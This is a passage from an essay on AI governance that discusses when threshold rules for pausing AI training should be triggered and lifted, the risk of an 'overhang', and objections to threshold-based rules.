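The rule also needs an exit condition, or developers will resist declaring anything. This condition should be as specific as the trigger. It should require either that even the top of the plausible range is below the dangerous level, or that the safeguards have survived a serious attempt to break them. A later test that finds no significant effect isn't enough. The 2026 trial of novices in the laboratory found none, but its plausible range included a 2.6-fold improvement.

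Lifting a limit on training can be risky. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers keep finding better training methods during the pause, and once the limit is lifted, models may jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. The designer can relax the limit in stages and test at each one, or restrict some of the research as well as the training.

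### The case against threshold rules

One objection to the hospital rule is that danger usually rises gradually. A model that can complete a 13-hour break-in is almost as dangerous as one that can complete a 14-hour break-in, yet the rule would treat them very differently. Developers would have a strong incentive to stop at 13 hours. Safeguards that grow steadily with ability would avoid this jump, but they are harder to write into law, and violations are harder to detect.

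Thresholds also focus attention on dangers that people have already identified. Tests for biology, hacking and automated research reveal little about harms nobody anticipated, so a model that stays below every threshold may look safer than it is. Some requirements, such as secure storage, monitoring and incident reports, should therefore apply to every advanced model, whatever its test scores.

A third objection comes from the cost rule. If a miss would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule requires action at a probability of 0.1 percent. Hardly any advanced model could get below that, so the trigger would always be on. Larsen and colleagues take a similar position. They think the reasons for slowing down are already good enough, and they are not very worried that perplexity lacks a clear danger level. Anyone who agrees with them about how much worse a miss would be has reason to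 argue for slowing down now rather than for a cleverer trigger. The trigger is still useful to people who think the two errors are closer in severity.

A developer that keeps its own rule may fall behind one that doesn't. Altman and Brockman give this as a reason for shared limits, and say that OpenAI's pause in September significantly hurt its competitive position. Legal thresholds can solve this problem within a country but not between countries.

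Without a rule, people have to decide at the time, under commercial pressure and with incomplete evidence. That has some appeal, because no rule from 2023 anticipated the models of 2026. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the pace of AI sooner or later, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. A mediocre threshold with a known level, an outside check and a fixed date for review seems a better starting point than one that officials write in the week after an accident. The date matters because it is easier to agree on than a definition, and OpenAI and Microsoft could never settle what AGI meant.
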